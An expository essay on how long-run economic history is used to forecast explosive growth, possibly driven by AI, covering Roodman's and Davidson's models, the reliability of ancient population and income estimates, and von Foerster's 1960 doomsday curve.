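# How the choice of past transitions changes forecasts of explosive economic growth

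## What it means to forecast growth from long-run history

Most economic forecasts start from the last few decades. In a small literature, researchers start from the first farmers or earlier and ask whether the world economy, which has sped up before, might do so again. Some conclude that growth could become many times faster within this century, most plausibly because of artificial intelligence (AI). Their answers depend heavily on which stretch of the past they use, because the two records of growth they could reasonably consult suggest very different futures.

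One record covers income per person in the leading economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the growth economist Charles Jones puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, enough to make people nearly twenty times richer. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, compares US income per person since 1870 with a line that rises 2% every year. Income fell in the Depression and rebounded with the Second World War, but the line fits the whole period well. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time, and none raised the growth rate for long.

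The other record covers 10,000 years or more of gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), a paper from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assembles a GWP series that starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The table below gives average growth rates calculated from that series and the doubling time for each, which is the number of years the economy needs to double at that rate (about 70 divided by the growth rate in percent).

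| Period | GWP growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820–1950 | 1.5% | 46 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 years |

Economic growth has sped up unevenly. It was slower in the first millennium CE than its average over the previous five millennia, and it has been slower since 1973 than in the boom after the Second World War. Still, the world economy once took thousands of years to double and now takes about twenty.

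The two records conflict less than they appear to, since total output also rises when population grows and when poorer countries catch up with richer ones. The time span matters more. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, another Open Philanthropy report, that income per person in England and France also accelerates if the series goes back far enough. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), incomes in Britain and Sweden barely grew from the early 14th century to the start of the 18th, despite windmills and the printing press, and then grew by around 1.5% a year over the last two centuries. Starting the data in 1870 rather than 1300 leaves out this jump and makes growth look constant.

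### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

When the growth rate stays the same, growth is exponential and the doubling time is fixed. An economy growing at 2% doubles every 35 years whether it is tiny or enormous. In hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B is the scale exponent. If B is 0, size drops out of the equation and growth is exponential. Any B above 0 makes it hyperbolic. (Roodman and Davidson mostly write "superexponential", a slightly wider word that also covers curves whose growth rate keeps rising without ever reaching infinity.)

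The value of B determines how fast doubling times shrink. Suppose B is 1, so that an economy twice the size grows twice as fast, and suppose the first doubling takes 100 years. The next takes 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 200 years. The curve reaches infinity at that point, which is called the explosion date. With B at 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the total is longer but still finite, at roughly 340 years. The explosion date is a property of the equation, and nobody in this literature expects infinite output. Roodman suggests that one could read such a result as indicating a direction, in that output may become vastly larger before something the equation leaves out limits growth.

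### Language, farming, industry and the food supply

A few large changes in how people lived underlie the growth rates. Modern language emerged some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Roodman (2020) argues in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to the technical paper, that human development took on its modern character then, because people could spread a better way to make a handaxe by talking. Before that, it may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago, according to the rough chronology in the Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth*. Economists and forecasters treat changes of this size as transitions, meaning shifts from one lasting growth pattern to another.

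The effect of language on growth, unlike that of the other transitions, is inferred rather than measured. Roodman's longest series has only three entries from before 10,000 BCE (1 million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE), too few to detect a change 45,000 years ago.

For most of history, an estimate of output is an estimate of population multiplied by a guess at income per person. This approach relies on the English economist Thomas Malthus's argument that when a society learned to grow more food, its population grew until the average person was about as poor as before. If income stays near subsistence, output and population rise together, so population can stand in for output. As Roodman notes, most people did live barely above subsistence until about 1800, so growth in gross world product (GWP) before then was mostly population growth.

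In Roodman's figures, population grew about 260-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while income per person less than doubled, from $400 to $712. Between 1820 and 2019, population grew about sevenfold and income per person nearly fourteenfold. The earlier comparison is weaker evidence because the $400 is an assumed subsistence level. For many dates before 1500, Roodman also filled in income by assuming that its logarithm rose in proportion to the logarithm of population, so the Malthusian pattern is partly a result of his assumptions.

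The link between food and population also gives a reason for growth to accelerate. Unlike a plow, an idea can be used by everyone at once. Doubling the workers and tools therefore doubles output, and improving know-how as well more than doubles it. The extra output feeds more people, who have more ideas. Davidson argues that this loop broke in the rich countries around 1880, with the demographic transition, after which higher income was associated with fewer children. Growth in income per person at the frontier stopped accelerating soon afterwards, roughly as the theory predicts. Much of the interest in AI comes from the possibility that machines could do the work and produce the ideas, so that more output could again lead to more labor and more ideas.

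### The outside view

The case for using history as far back as the Neolithic to forecast growth in the 2050s draws on the psychology of prediction. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely too much on singular information and too little on distributional information. They proposed choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate, and then adjusting the intuitive estimate toward the average of that class, with a larger adjustment when the outcome is less predictable. Forecasting from similar cases later became known as the "outside view",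 and forecasting from the details as the "inside view".

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team that set out in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After about a year of work, its members guessed they needed about two more years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall similar teams. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke, but defends forecasting from similar cases on general grounds, provided the reference class is suitable.

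Forecasting growth from long-run history means asking how growth has changed in the past, without having to know what would change it next. This looks like a guard against missing another transition like the farming and industrial revolutions, which hardly anyone foresaw. The inside view of this century, as Roodman describes it, includes no such transition. Population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection, income in rich countries stays on trend, catch-up growth fades, and world economic growth settles at 2.5% a year or less.

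The method is an awkward fit for economic growth, though, because a publisher can look up thousands of novels, while a growth forecaster has one world economy and perhaps three transitions to study. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant distributional data. They also granted that their procedure is very unlikely to predict an outcome beyond everything yet observed, such as growth several times faster than any in the table. People in this debate nonetheless use this conservative method to predict growth that fast.

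A forecast from long-run history also depends on the choice of reference class. Kahneman and Tversky described a trade-off in this choice. A broad class may give the best estimate of the spread of outcomes but include cases too different to compare, while a narrow class offers a natural comparison but may leave the new case outside its range. For growth, this trade-off reproduces the conflict between the two records. The leading economies show no lasting acceleration since 1870, but acceleration is the main feature of world output over the last ten millennia. Forecasting from either record means taking an outside view, so favoring the outside view does not help us choose between them.

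The historical data forecasters see may well influence their forecasts. Davidson cites a survey in which experts expected world output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year through 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. The organizers had given them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent US growth, but nothing on the acceleration of growth over longer periods. Before considering any theory, Davidson is inclined to favor the recent record of steady growth for near-term forecasts, because its data are newer and better, and to give the long-run record more weight the further ahead one forecasts.

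### From 3% to 30%

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. Ten years at that rate would multiply world output nearly fourteenfold, about as much as it grew from 1950 to 2019. Transformative AI is AI whose economic effect would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's who drafted a report on when such AI might arrive, quantified this as AI that drives GWP growth to around 20–30% a year. The two thresholds are close, which is why arguments about economic history come up so often in debates about AI timelines.

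The simplest way to forecast explosive growth from the long-run record needs no statistics. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continues, growth will reach 30% in a few decades. Davidson presents this as a naive extrapolation, but it follows a hyperbolic curve, on which each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. If B is exactly 1, the three rises take 3,000, 300 and 30 years. If B is 0.5, they take twice as long.

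Compared with the table, the acceleration that the naive version predicts is already overdue. World growth first held above 3% from about 1950. Thirty years later was 1980 and sixty years later was 2010, yet growth averaged 3.4% between 1973 and 2019. A defender can reply that the last half-century is a pause. Roodman finds it hard to rule out that steady growth is a temporary deviation, though it could equally be the start of a slowdown. Three growth rates are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

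Researchers can forecast more carefully in three ways. Some, like Roodman, fit a single accelerating curve to the whole series and extrapolate it. Others, following the economist Robin Hanson, divide history into growth modes, long periods that each have a roughly constant growth rate, and extrapolate from how one mode has succeeded another. Researchers can also ignore growth rates, count the past transitions, and use the count to estimate the probability of another within a given time.

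Forecasting growth from long-run history requires several choices before any calculation. The forecaster must choose whether to track world output, population, or income in the leading countries, and then how to divide history into periods. Where the record starts matters because figures from before farming are largely conjecture. Where it ends matters too, because a record that stops before the demographic transition omits the years that fit acceleration worst. Fitting a smooth curve makes the industrial revolution an ordinary part of a long climb, while fitting a step change makes it a one-time rise in the growth rate, with no steady acceleration before or after. The forecaster must also decide whether to count language as a past transition, which makes three instead of two, and then whether AI is the kind of thing that could be the next.

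## Choosing a data series and checking how far it can be trusted

The choice of data series can move a forecast based on the long historical record by more than a century. Roodman fitted the same accelerating curve to several series starting in 10,000 BCE and got a median explosion date of 2047 for gross world product (GWP) and 2175 for population. He attributes the later date to the worldwide fall in birth rates, which slowed population growth while income per person kept rising. He prefers GWP to population because a society can reinvest its output in tools, knowledge and people, whereas a model of population alone treats people as the only source of more people.

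For most of the record, though, an output series still relies on population estimates, since output before 1820 grew mainly because population did. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose income estimates most of this literature uses, wrote in *The World Economy* (2003) that the most comprehensive evidence from before 1820 is for population. How far to trust a curve fitted to ten millennia therefore depends largely on how well we can estimate early population sizes, such as the number of people alive in 5000 BCE.

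### How researchers estimated ancient populations

Newberry's (2023) survey of the available series, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, describes three ways to estimate past populations. Geneticists can date mutations found in living people and infer how large the population was when they arose. Archaeologists can count bones, tools and pots, on the assumption that more people leave more behind. Newberry judges that neither method can yet supply a world total across many millennia. Nearly all the published series use the third method, educated guesswork. At best, this means adding up specialists' regional estimates and adjusting them for stated reasons, and at worst it means picking figures to match a story about history.

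The usual source for dates before 10,000 BCE is Edward Deevey's 1960 article in *Scientific American*. Deevey put the human population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey calculated these figures by multiplying a guessed population density by a guessed inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, for example, Deevey multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometer by 85 million square kilometers to get about 1 million people. Deevey assumed that the inhabited area kept growing, so some of the population growth in the series comes from that assumption.

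Hanson dismissed Deevey's figures as "forty year old speculations" and used newer ones. Roodman checked the replacements and found them no better. One came from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, which put the population at 500,000 between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Weiss had assumed 0.28 people per square kilometer across 34.5 million square kilometers, which gives 9.65 million people, about nineteen times the published figure. When Roodman wrote to ask, Weiss readily accepted that the paper probably contained an error. The other replacement, 20,000 people in 2 million BCE, came from genetic evidence of a population bottleneck. That figure describes the breeding population from which living people descend, which may have been a small fraction of the people alive at the time. Roodman went back to Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them.

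The main source from 10,000 BCE onward is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones wrote that they had not just pulled the figures out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." Newberry found that for dates before 10,000 BCE, they reasoned partly from the density of present-day gorilla populations.

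In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, published in the *Journal of Economic History*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2023) examined how McEvedy and Jones produced the atlas's estimates. He concluded that many are little more than guesses, and that econometric results based on them are unreliable. The 2021 working paper behind the article has many examples. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones mentioned a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet they reported populations back to 400 BCE. For the Maghreb, they said there was really nothing to base a calculation on before the 19th century, but they gave figures for earlier centuries anyway.

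Guinnane inferred from McEvedy and Jones's text and numbers that they used four overlapping techniques. The most respectable is to start from the first census and work backward. Historians can do this well if they have records of births and deaths, but even for England and Wales, where the records are unusually good, the best-known reconstruction goes back only to 1541. McEvedy and Jones mostly had no such records and seem to have chosen round numbers. In their atlas, England gains 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 by 1700, and Austria gains 250,000 every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. They also assigned the same growth rate to places they thought were similar. For 35% of countries, population grows by the same proportion between 1 and 1000 CE.

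The other two techniques matter more for forecasting growth. First, especially for dates before 1500, McEvedy and Jones often estimated population by judging what kind of economy a place had and how many people such an economy could feed. Using their population figures to measure the size of the economy is therefore circular. Second, they adjusted figures to fit a curve. They defended their low world total for 1 CE by saying it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted as the pattern of human population growth. A forecaster who fits a curve to that total to find the pattern will partly recover what McEvedy and Jones assumed.

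Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares individual countries, but some of the errors would also affect a world total. Giving a third of all countries the same growth rate produces errors that would not cancel out when the countries are added together, as independent errors would tend to.

Most of this literature builds on Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, which found that over most of history the population's growth rate was proportional to its size. According to Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, all of Kremer's estimates between 10,000 and 400 BCE seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

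Later work has relied on that paragraph. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) reused Kremer's series, which has seven population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 500 BCE: 4, 5, 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million. The same seven numbers appear in Roodman's table, where they make up a fifth of the 35 observations behind the 2047 explosion date. Garfinkel concluded that we are largely ignorant about premodern growth rates. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than informal argument.

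### How they estimated ancient incomes

To estimate output from population, researchers need income per person. Maddison estimated it for 1 CE, 1000, 1500 and a growing number of later dates, but not for any date before 1 CE. DeLong (1998) was the first to extend a series of world output back to 1 million BCE, inferring income from population growth.

DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth, on the Malthusian reasoning that if better-off people raise more children, fast population growth is a sign of higher income. From the early 19th century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. DeLong applied that slope to Kremer's population growth rates for the previous million years. Roodman objects that the slope comes from a period when economies were escaping the Malthusian limit, and may not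 hold for periods when that limit still constrained them. DeLong had also filled in some of the data points behind the slope with estimates.

DeLong also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for improvements in the quality and variety of goods, which standard statistics largely miss. This makes modern growth look faster relative to ancient growth. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also became better and more varied in many places between 800 and 1800, and he had no way to measure by how much.

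Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's dates by making income per person rise and fall with population. This method is unreliable when many people die at once. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

The two income series differ on when growth sped up. In Maddison's series, world income per person fell from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method instead gives a rise from $404 to $494 over the first millennium, then a small increase to $512 by 1500. Combined with McEvedy and Jones's population totals, Maddison's incomes imply that output growth more than tripled, from 0.04% a year before 1000 to 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500. DeLong's imply a smaller increase, from 0.06% to 0.10%.

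This difference has a moderate effect on the forecast. When Roodman ended both series in 2000, switching to DeLong's figures lowered the scale exponent (B) from 0.60 to 0.52 and moved the median explosion date from 2031 to 2022. The research group AI Impacts also relied on DeLong's series. Its *Historical economic growth trends* calls the income estimates crude and the overall figures plausible, but acknowledges that the group had not analyzed them in depth.

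Income estimates are still improving, mostly for places and periods that were already the best documented. Koch, Stojkoski and Hidalgo (2024), in *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning*, estimated missing income figures from the birthplaces, places of death and occupations of hundreds of thousands of historical figures. Because their estimates cover Europe and North America over the past seven centuries, they can refine estimates of Western growth but do not help estimate world output in 1 CE.

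### Why the series agree

The main population series agree closely. Roodman notes that estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. DeLong wrote of a chart of eight such series that their closeness does not mean the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same." Researchers mostly copied and adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are roughly right than it would be if they had worked independently.

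The copying extends to HYDE (the History Database of the Global Environment), the newest and most detailed source, which climate modelers use. Newberry considers HYDE slightly better than the other population series from 5000 BCE on, but found it essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones, apart from better United Nations data for recent decades and some subnational estimates of unclear origin. Roodman decided against using its population figures because many are interpolations, which a statistical model would count as extra observations although they contain no new information.

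The table shows where the main series get their figures.

| Series | Starts | Population before 1500 | Income before 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 10,000 BCE | Guesses, partly adapted from earlier authors | None |
| Kremer | 1 million BCE | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | None |
| DeLong | 1 million BCE | Kremer | Inferred from population growth |
| Maddison | 1 CE | Mostly McEvedy and Jones | Maddison's own estimates |
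| HYDE | 10,000 BCE | Mostly McEvedy and Jones | None |
| Roodman | 1 million BCE | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | Maddison, with the gaps filled in |

Maddison did the most to revise the figures he borrowed. By Guinnane's count, he changed 23% of McEvedy and Jones's country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. He doubled the population estimate for Peru in 1000 and more than doubled the 1500 estimate for what became the United States. Where later research existed, it often changed the estimates substantially, but most places have had no such research.

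The remaining series do not offer much independent support either. Jean-Noël Biraben, a French demographer, said he had neither the means nor the time to gather new data, so he collated published figures, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. Newberry could not find where the United Nations got its figures for dates before 1950. McEvedy and Jones relied on work from the 1940s. They also said their world totals agreed with earlier ones largely by construction. Guinnane points this out because several economists have cited that agreement as an endorsement.

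Combining series that do differ creates another problem, because a change of source can look like a change in population. A widely used table from the U.S. Census Bureau collects estimates from several authors and lists the lowest and highest for each date. The low column has 100 million people in 500 BCE, 162 million in 400 BCE and 150 million in 200 BCE. Taken literally, these figures imply that population grew by nearly 0.5% a year for a century, faster than in the 18th century, and then declined. Collins's blog post *World population 500BC* traces the surge to a change of source. McEvedy and Jones have no figure for 400 BCE, so for that date alone the low column uses an estimate from Biraben, whose figures for the period are higher. When the two sources are separated, the surge becomes a gentle rise.

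### How much depends on the population in 1 CE

Errors in the ancient data may undermine the important conclusion that growth was speeding up throughout the farming era. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Population growth then averages 0.037% a year before 1 CE and 0.061% a year between then and 1500. This apparent acceleration, long before industry, is among the main pieces of evidence for the conclusion.

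The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's work, pointed out that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for 1 CE could change the result, and that the real error could easily be larger. Raising the figure by half, to 255 million, reverses the result, with growth of 0.042% a year before 1 CE and 0.034% after.

An error of that size is well within the range of published estimates. In the U.S. Census Bureau's table, estimates for 1 CE run from McEvedy and Jones's 170 million to 400 million. Biraben's is exactly 255 million. The demographer Ralph Thomlinson gives 200 million. Carl Haub, another demographer, and a 1999 United Nations report both give 300 million, and an earlier United Nations report gives 200 to 400 million. The next table shows what each figure would imply if the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500.

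| Population in 1 CE | Who gives this figure | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth per year, 1–1500 CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | McEvedy and Jones | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 200 million | Thomlinson | 0.039% | 0.050% |
| 255 million | Biraben | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| 300 million | Haub; United Nations (1999) | 0.043% | 0.023% |
| 400 million | United Nations (1973), upper limit | 0.046% | 0.004% |

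The two rates are equal if the population in 1 CE was about 231 million, 36% above McEvedy and Jones's figure. Growth speeds up under a lower estimate and slows down under a higher one.

Combining one source's figure for 1 CE with another's for 1500 is a little unfair, since a source with a higher total at one date may also have a higher total at the other. Biraben gives 460 million people in 1500 and the United Nations gives 500 million. Using each source's own figures for both dates, growth after 1 CE is 0.039% and 0.034% a year, respectively, still slower than before. A later end date helps the case for acceleration more. If the second period runs to 1700, when McEvedy and Jones have 610 million people, growth speeds up from 0.042% to 0.051% a year even with 255 million people in 1 CE. Growth then slows only if the population in 1 CE was above about 294 million, as it is in several of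 the estimates.

The figure for 1 CE has this much influence because it ends one period and begins the next, so raising it increases the earlier growth rate and lowers the later one. The second period is also much shorter, 1,500 years against 10,000, so the same error changes the later rate almost seven times as much as the earlier one. An error at the start of the record matters far less. The Census Bureau's table gives a range of 1 million to 10 million people for 10,000 BCE. Anywhere in that range, growth to 170 million in 1 CE averages between 0.028% and 0.051% a year, slower than the 0.061% that follows.

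Maddison compared Biraben's population estimates with McEvedy and Jones's and preferred the latter as more detailed and better documented. Biraben estimates that world population fell from 255 million in 1 CE to 206 million by 400 and only recovered to 254 million by 1000. McEvedy and Jones have it rising from 170 million to 265 million over the same period, but they chose the starting figure partly because it produced a rising curve. The evidence does not settle which series is closer to the truth, so we cannot tell from it whether growth sped up after 1 CE.

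### Roodman's test for errors

Roodman used margins of error from HYDE to test whether errors in the ancient figures distort the forecast. HYDE's compilers put the uncertainty of their population figures at 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE, but did not say how confident they were that the true values lay within those margins. Roodman used the margins to give the oldest observations about a third as much weight as modern ones, and also to shift the whole GWP series down, and then up, by more at dates with wider margins. The shift divides or multiplies output by 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, by 2.1 in 1 CE and by about 1.01 today.

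Shifting all the values in the same direction barely changed the forecast. Shifting them down lowered B from 0.55 to 0.49 and moved the median explosion date from 2047 to 2050. Shifting them up raised B to 0.62 and moved the date to 2043. Both changes in the date are smaller than the original estimate's standard error of eight years.

This is reassuring if the estimates are too high, or too low, throughout the record, but it does not test an error at a single date. A growth rate depends on the ratio between one value and the next, so when both move in the same direction, much of the change cancels out. In Roodman's unadjusted series, output grows by 0.039% a year before 1 CE and 0.083% a year from then until 1500. Raising every value changes these rates to 0.036% and 0.054%, so growth still accelerates. Raising only the 1 CE figure, by the same factor of 2.1, changes them to 0.046% and 0.033%,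 so growth slows.

Errors of this second type might well not change the explosion date much either, because the fit also draws on the enormous and better-documented rise in output since 1820. But they could undermine the claim that growth was already accelerating before then. A stricter test would draw a separate error for each date, refit the curve, and repeat this thousands of times. It would also have to correlate errors at neighboring dates, since whoever guessed too low for 1 CE probably guessed too low for 200 BCE and 200 CE as well.

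### What radiocarbon dates can add

Archaeologists can estimate population growth without using McEvedy and Jones's figures. They collect radiocarbon dates for charcoal, bone and other remains from a region and count how many fall in each period. If the amount of datable material left per person stays roughly constant, periods with more dates had larger populations.

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* applies this method worldwide and finds that the human population grew by about 0.04% a year during most of the Holocene, the period since about 12,000 years ago. This is close to the 0.037% a year implied by McEvedy and Jones's figures for the ten millennia before 1 CE. The match is stronger evidence than agreement among the copied series because the radiocarbon estimate relies on a different kind of data. However, it supports the average rate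 and provides little evidence about the trend, since a steady 0.04% and a rate that climbs from 0.01% to 0.1% could produce the same total growth.

The study's second finding is that societies taking up farming grew at the same rate as societies that were still foraging at the time, which is hard to reconcile with treating farming as a transition to faster growth. Newberry cites genetic evidence that suggests otherwise. A 2011 study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain found that agriculture made population growth five times as fast as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers.

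Garfinkel also gathered radiocarbon studies of individual regions, in which population often surges within a few thousand years. The researchers commonly link the surge to the start of intensive farming there. Roodman considered this the best part of Garfinkel's work because it suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different places, much as industry did later. But Garfinkel was unsure whether the researchers define "intensive farming" independently of the surges or apply the term to whatever farming came just before one. If they do the latter, the link between farming and growth is true by definition.

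Old deposits decay or wash away, which makes early populations look smaller and growth look faster unless researchers correct for the loss. The number of remains also depends on how people live. A village that burns fuel in the same hearths for generations may leave more datable charcoal per person than a band that moves every few weeks. The method is therefore weakest during transitions such as the adoption of farming, which are the periods of most interest. Christiano expected that, on a close look, he would not trust radiocarbon dates to track changes in growth while people were changing how they lived and what they made. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that these data are almost completely uninformative about the shape of growth. He rated the other premodern datasets lower, as probably almost completely uninformative.

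### Acceleration without the ancient data

Unreliable ancient figures cannot settle whether growth accelerated for ten thousand years. Christiano accepts that the population data for the years 1 to 1500 are extremely noisy, but argues that discarding them mostly returns people to what they believed before seeing the data.

The evidence that growth has sped up at all is stronger. Davidson notes that income per person in England and France accelerates over the centuries. This answers part of the objection to ancient data because it doesn't depend on knowing the world's population in 1 CE. The French series is good from 1280 onward and draws on wages and prices in original records, including those for work on Chartres Cathedral. In Roodman's version, French income per person grew by about 0.05% a year between 1300 and 1820, and by about 1.5% a year between 1820 and 2019. Errors in the medieval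 figures could not plausibly account for a difference that large.

The better data cover only one large change in the growth rate. French income per person, for example, was about $1,850 in 1400 and still only about $1,870 in 1820, in 2011 dollars. A forecaster who uses only data of this quality can be confident that growth rose sharply with industrialization, but loses most of the history that was supposed to show whether such rises recur.

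## Fitting a single accelerating curve

The simplest way to use the whole record is to assume that no transition is special and that one rule has linked the economy's size to its growth rate since farming began. A curve that keeps getting steeper will eventually produce periods that look like revolutions.

### The equation and a shortcut

The rule is the hyperbolic equation, growth rate = s × y^B, where y can be output or population. The easiest way to solve it is to track y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. By the chain rule of calculus, y^(−B) changes at a rate of −B × y^(−B) × growth rate. Replacing the growth rate with s × y^B leaves −B × s, which is a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date T, when y becomes infinite:

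y^(−B) = B × s × (T − t)

Here t is the current date. The growth rate is s divided by y^(−B), which works out to 1 / (B × (T − t)). Rearranging this gives a shortcut:

years left until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The constant s and the size of the economy have both dropped out, so a forecaster who knows B needs only today's growth rate to calculate the explosion date. If growth is 3.4% a year, the average from 1973 to 2019, output becomes infinite in 53 years if B is 0.55 and in 29 years if B is 1. Most of the acceleration comes late. With B at 0.55, growth reaches 30% a year only six years before the explosion date.

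The shortcut also provides a check on whether growth is hyperbolic. On a hyperbolic path, the number of years left until the explosion falls by one every year, which requires the growth rate to keep rising. If the growth rate stays constant, the predicted explosion date moves one year later every year.

### The doomsday forecast of 1960

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this equation to world population. They reasoned that most animals compete for food and space, so their populations grow more slowly when crowded. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster.

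They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the curve that fit them best. It had a B of about 1.01 and missed the estimates by about 7% on average. On this curve, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until it reaches infinity in late 2026. They gave the date as Friday 13 November.

That date was partly a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the estimate had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Time magazine said that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that he expected people to limit their numbers. The 1960 article ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat",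 a control mechanism to hold population steady by lowering the birth rate.

The date has now passed. The United Nations estimates that the world had 8.2 billion people in 2025, and its food agency reports an increase of 800 million since 2015, according to Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026). Those figures imply average growth of about 1% a year. The table compares the population given by the 1960 formula for the start of each year with estimates of the actual population. The estimates up to 1990 come from Kremer, and the last two from the United Nations figures.

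| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2015 | 15.5 | 7.4 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For about thirty years, population stayed ahead of the formula's predictions. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that the formula held until the 1990s. Under the formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016.

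The shortcut would have revealed the problem sooner. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman notes, and has since fallen by half. With B at 1.01, the curve reaches infinity in 47 years if growth is 2.1%, and in about a century if growth is 1%. The explosion date was already receding in the 1970s, while the population total still seemed to match the forecast. The growth rate is a better check on this kind of curve than the total, which reflects centuries of earlier growth and is slow to show a change.

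The forecast failed even though the curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates, so a close fit to the past is weak evidence that a curve will continue. Forecasters who still use the method can reply that von Foerster and his colleagues should have measured output instead of population, since output growth has slowed much less than population growth. To assess that reply, we need to know why growth should depend on size.

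### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and his colleagues had only a loose argument about cooperation. Kremer supplied an economic theory, which has three steps:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Doubling the population therefore doubles the growth rate of technology.
2. Better technology lets the land support more people, and population grows to match, as Malthus argued.
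3. Population growth therefore keeps pace with technological growth, which is proportional to population. So the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, and B is 1.

The second step also determines how strongly population responds to better technology. In Kremer's model, output equals technology multiplied by population raised to the power α, with the amount of land fixed. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

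Kremer tested the theory on 37 periods since 1 million BCE. Larger populations grew faster, which would not be expected if technology advanced at a pace unrelated to population. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual population growth (standard error 0.03). The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, he got 1.03 (standard error 0.08), or 1.22 if the data ended in 1960. He cautioned that a wide range of exponents fitted nearly as well.

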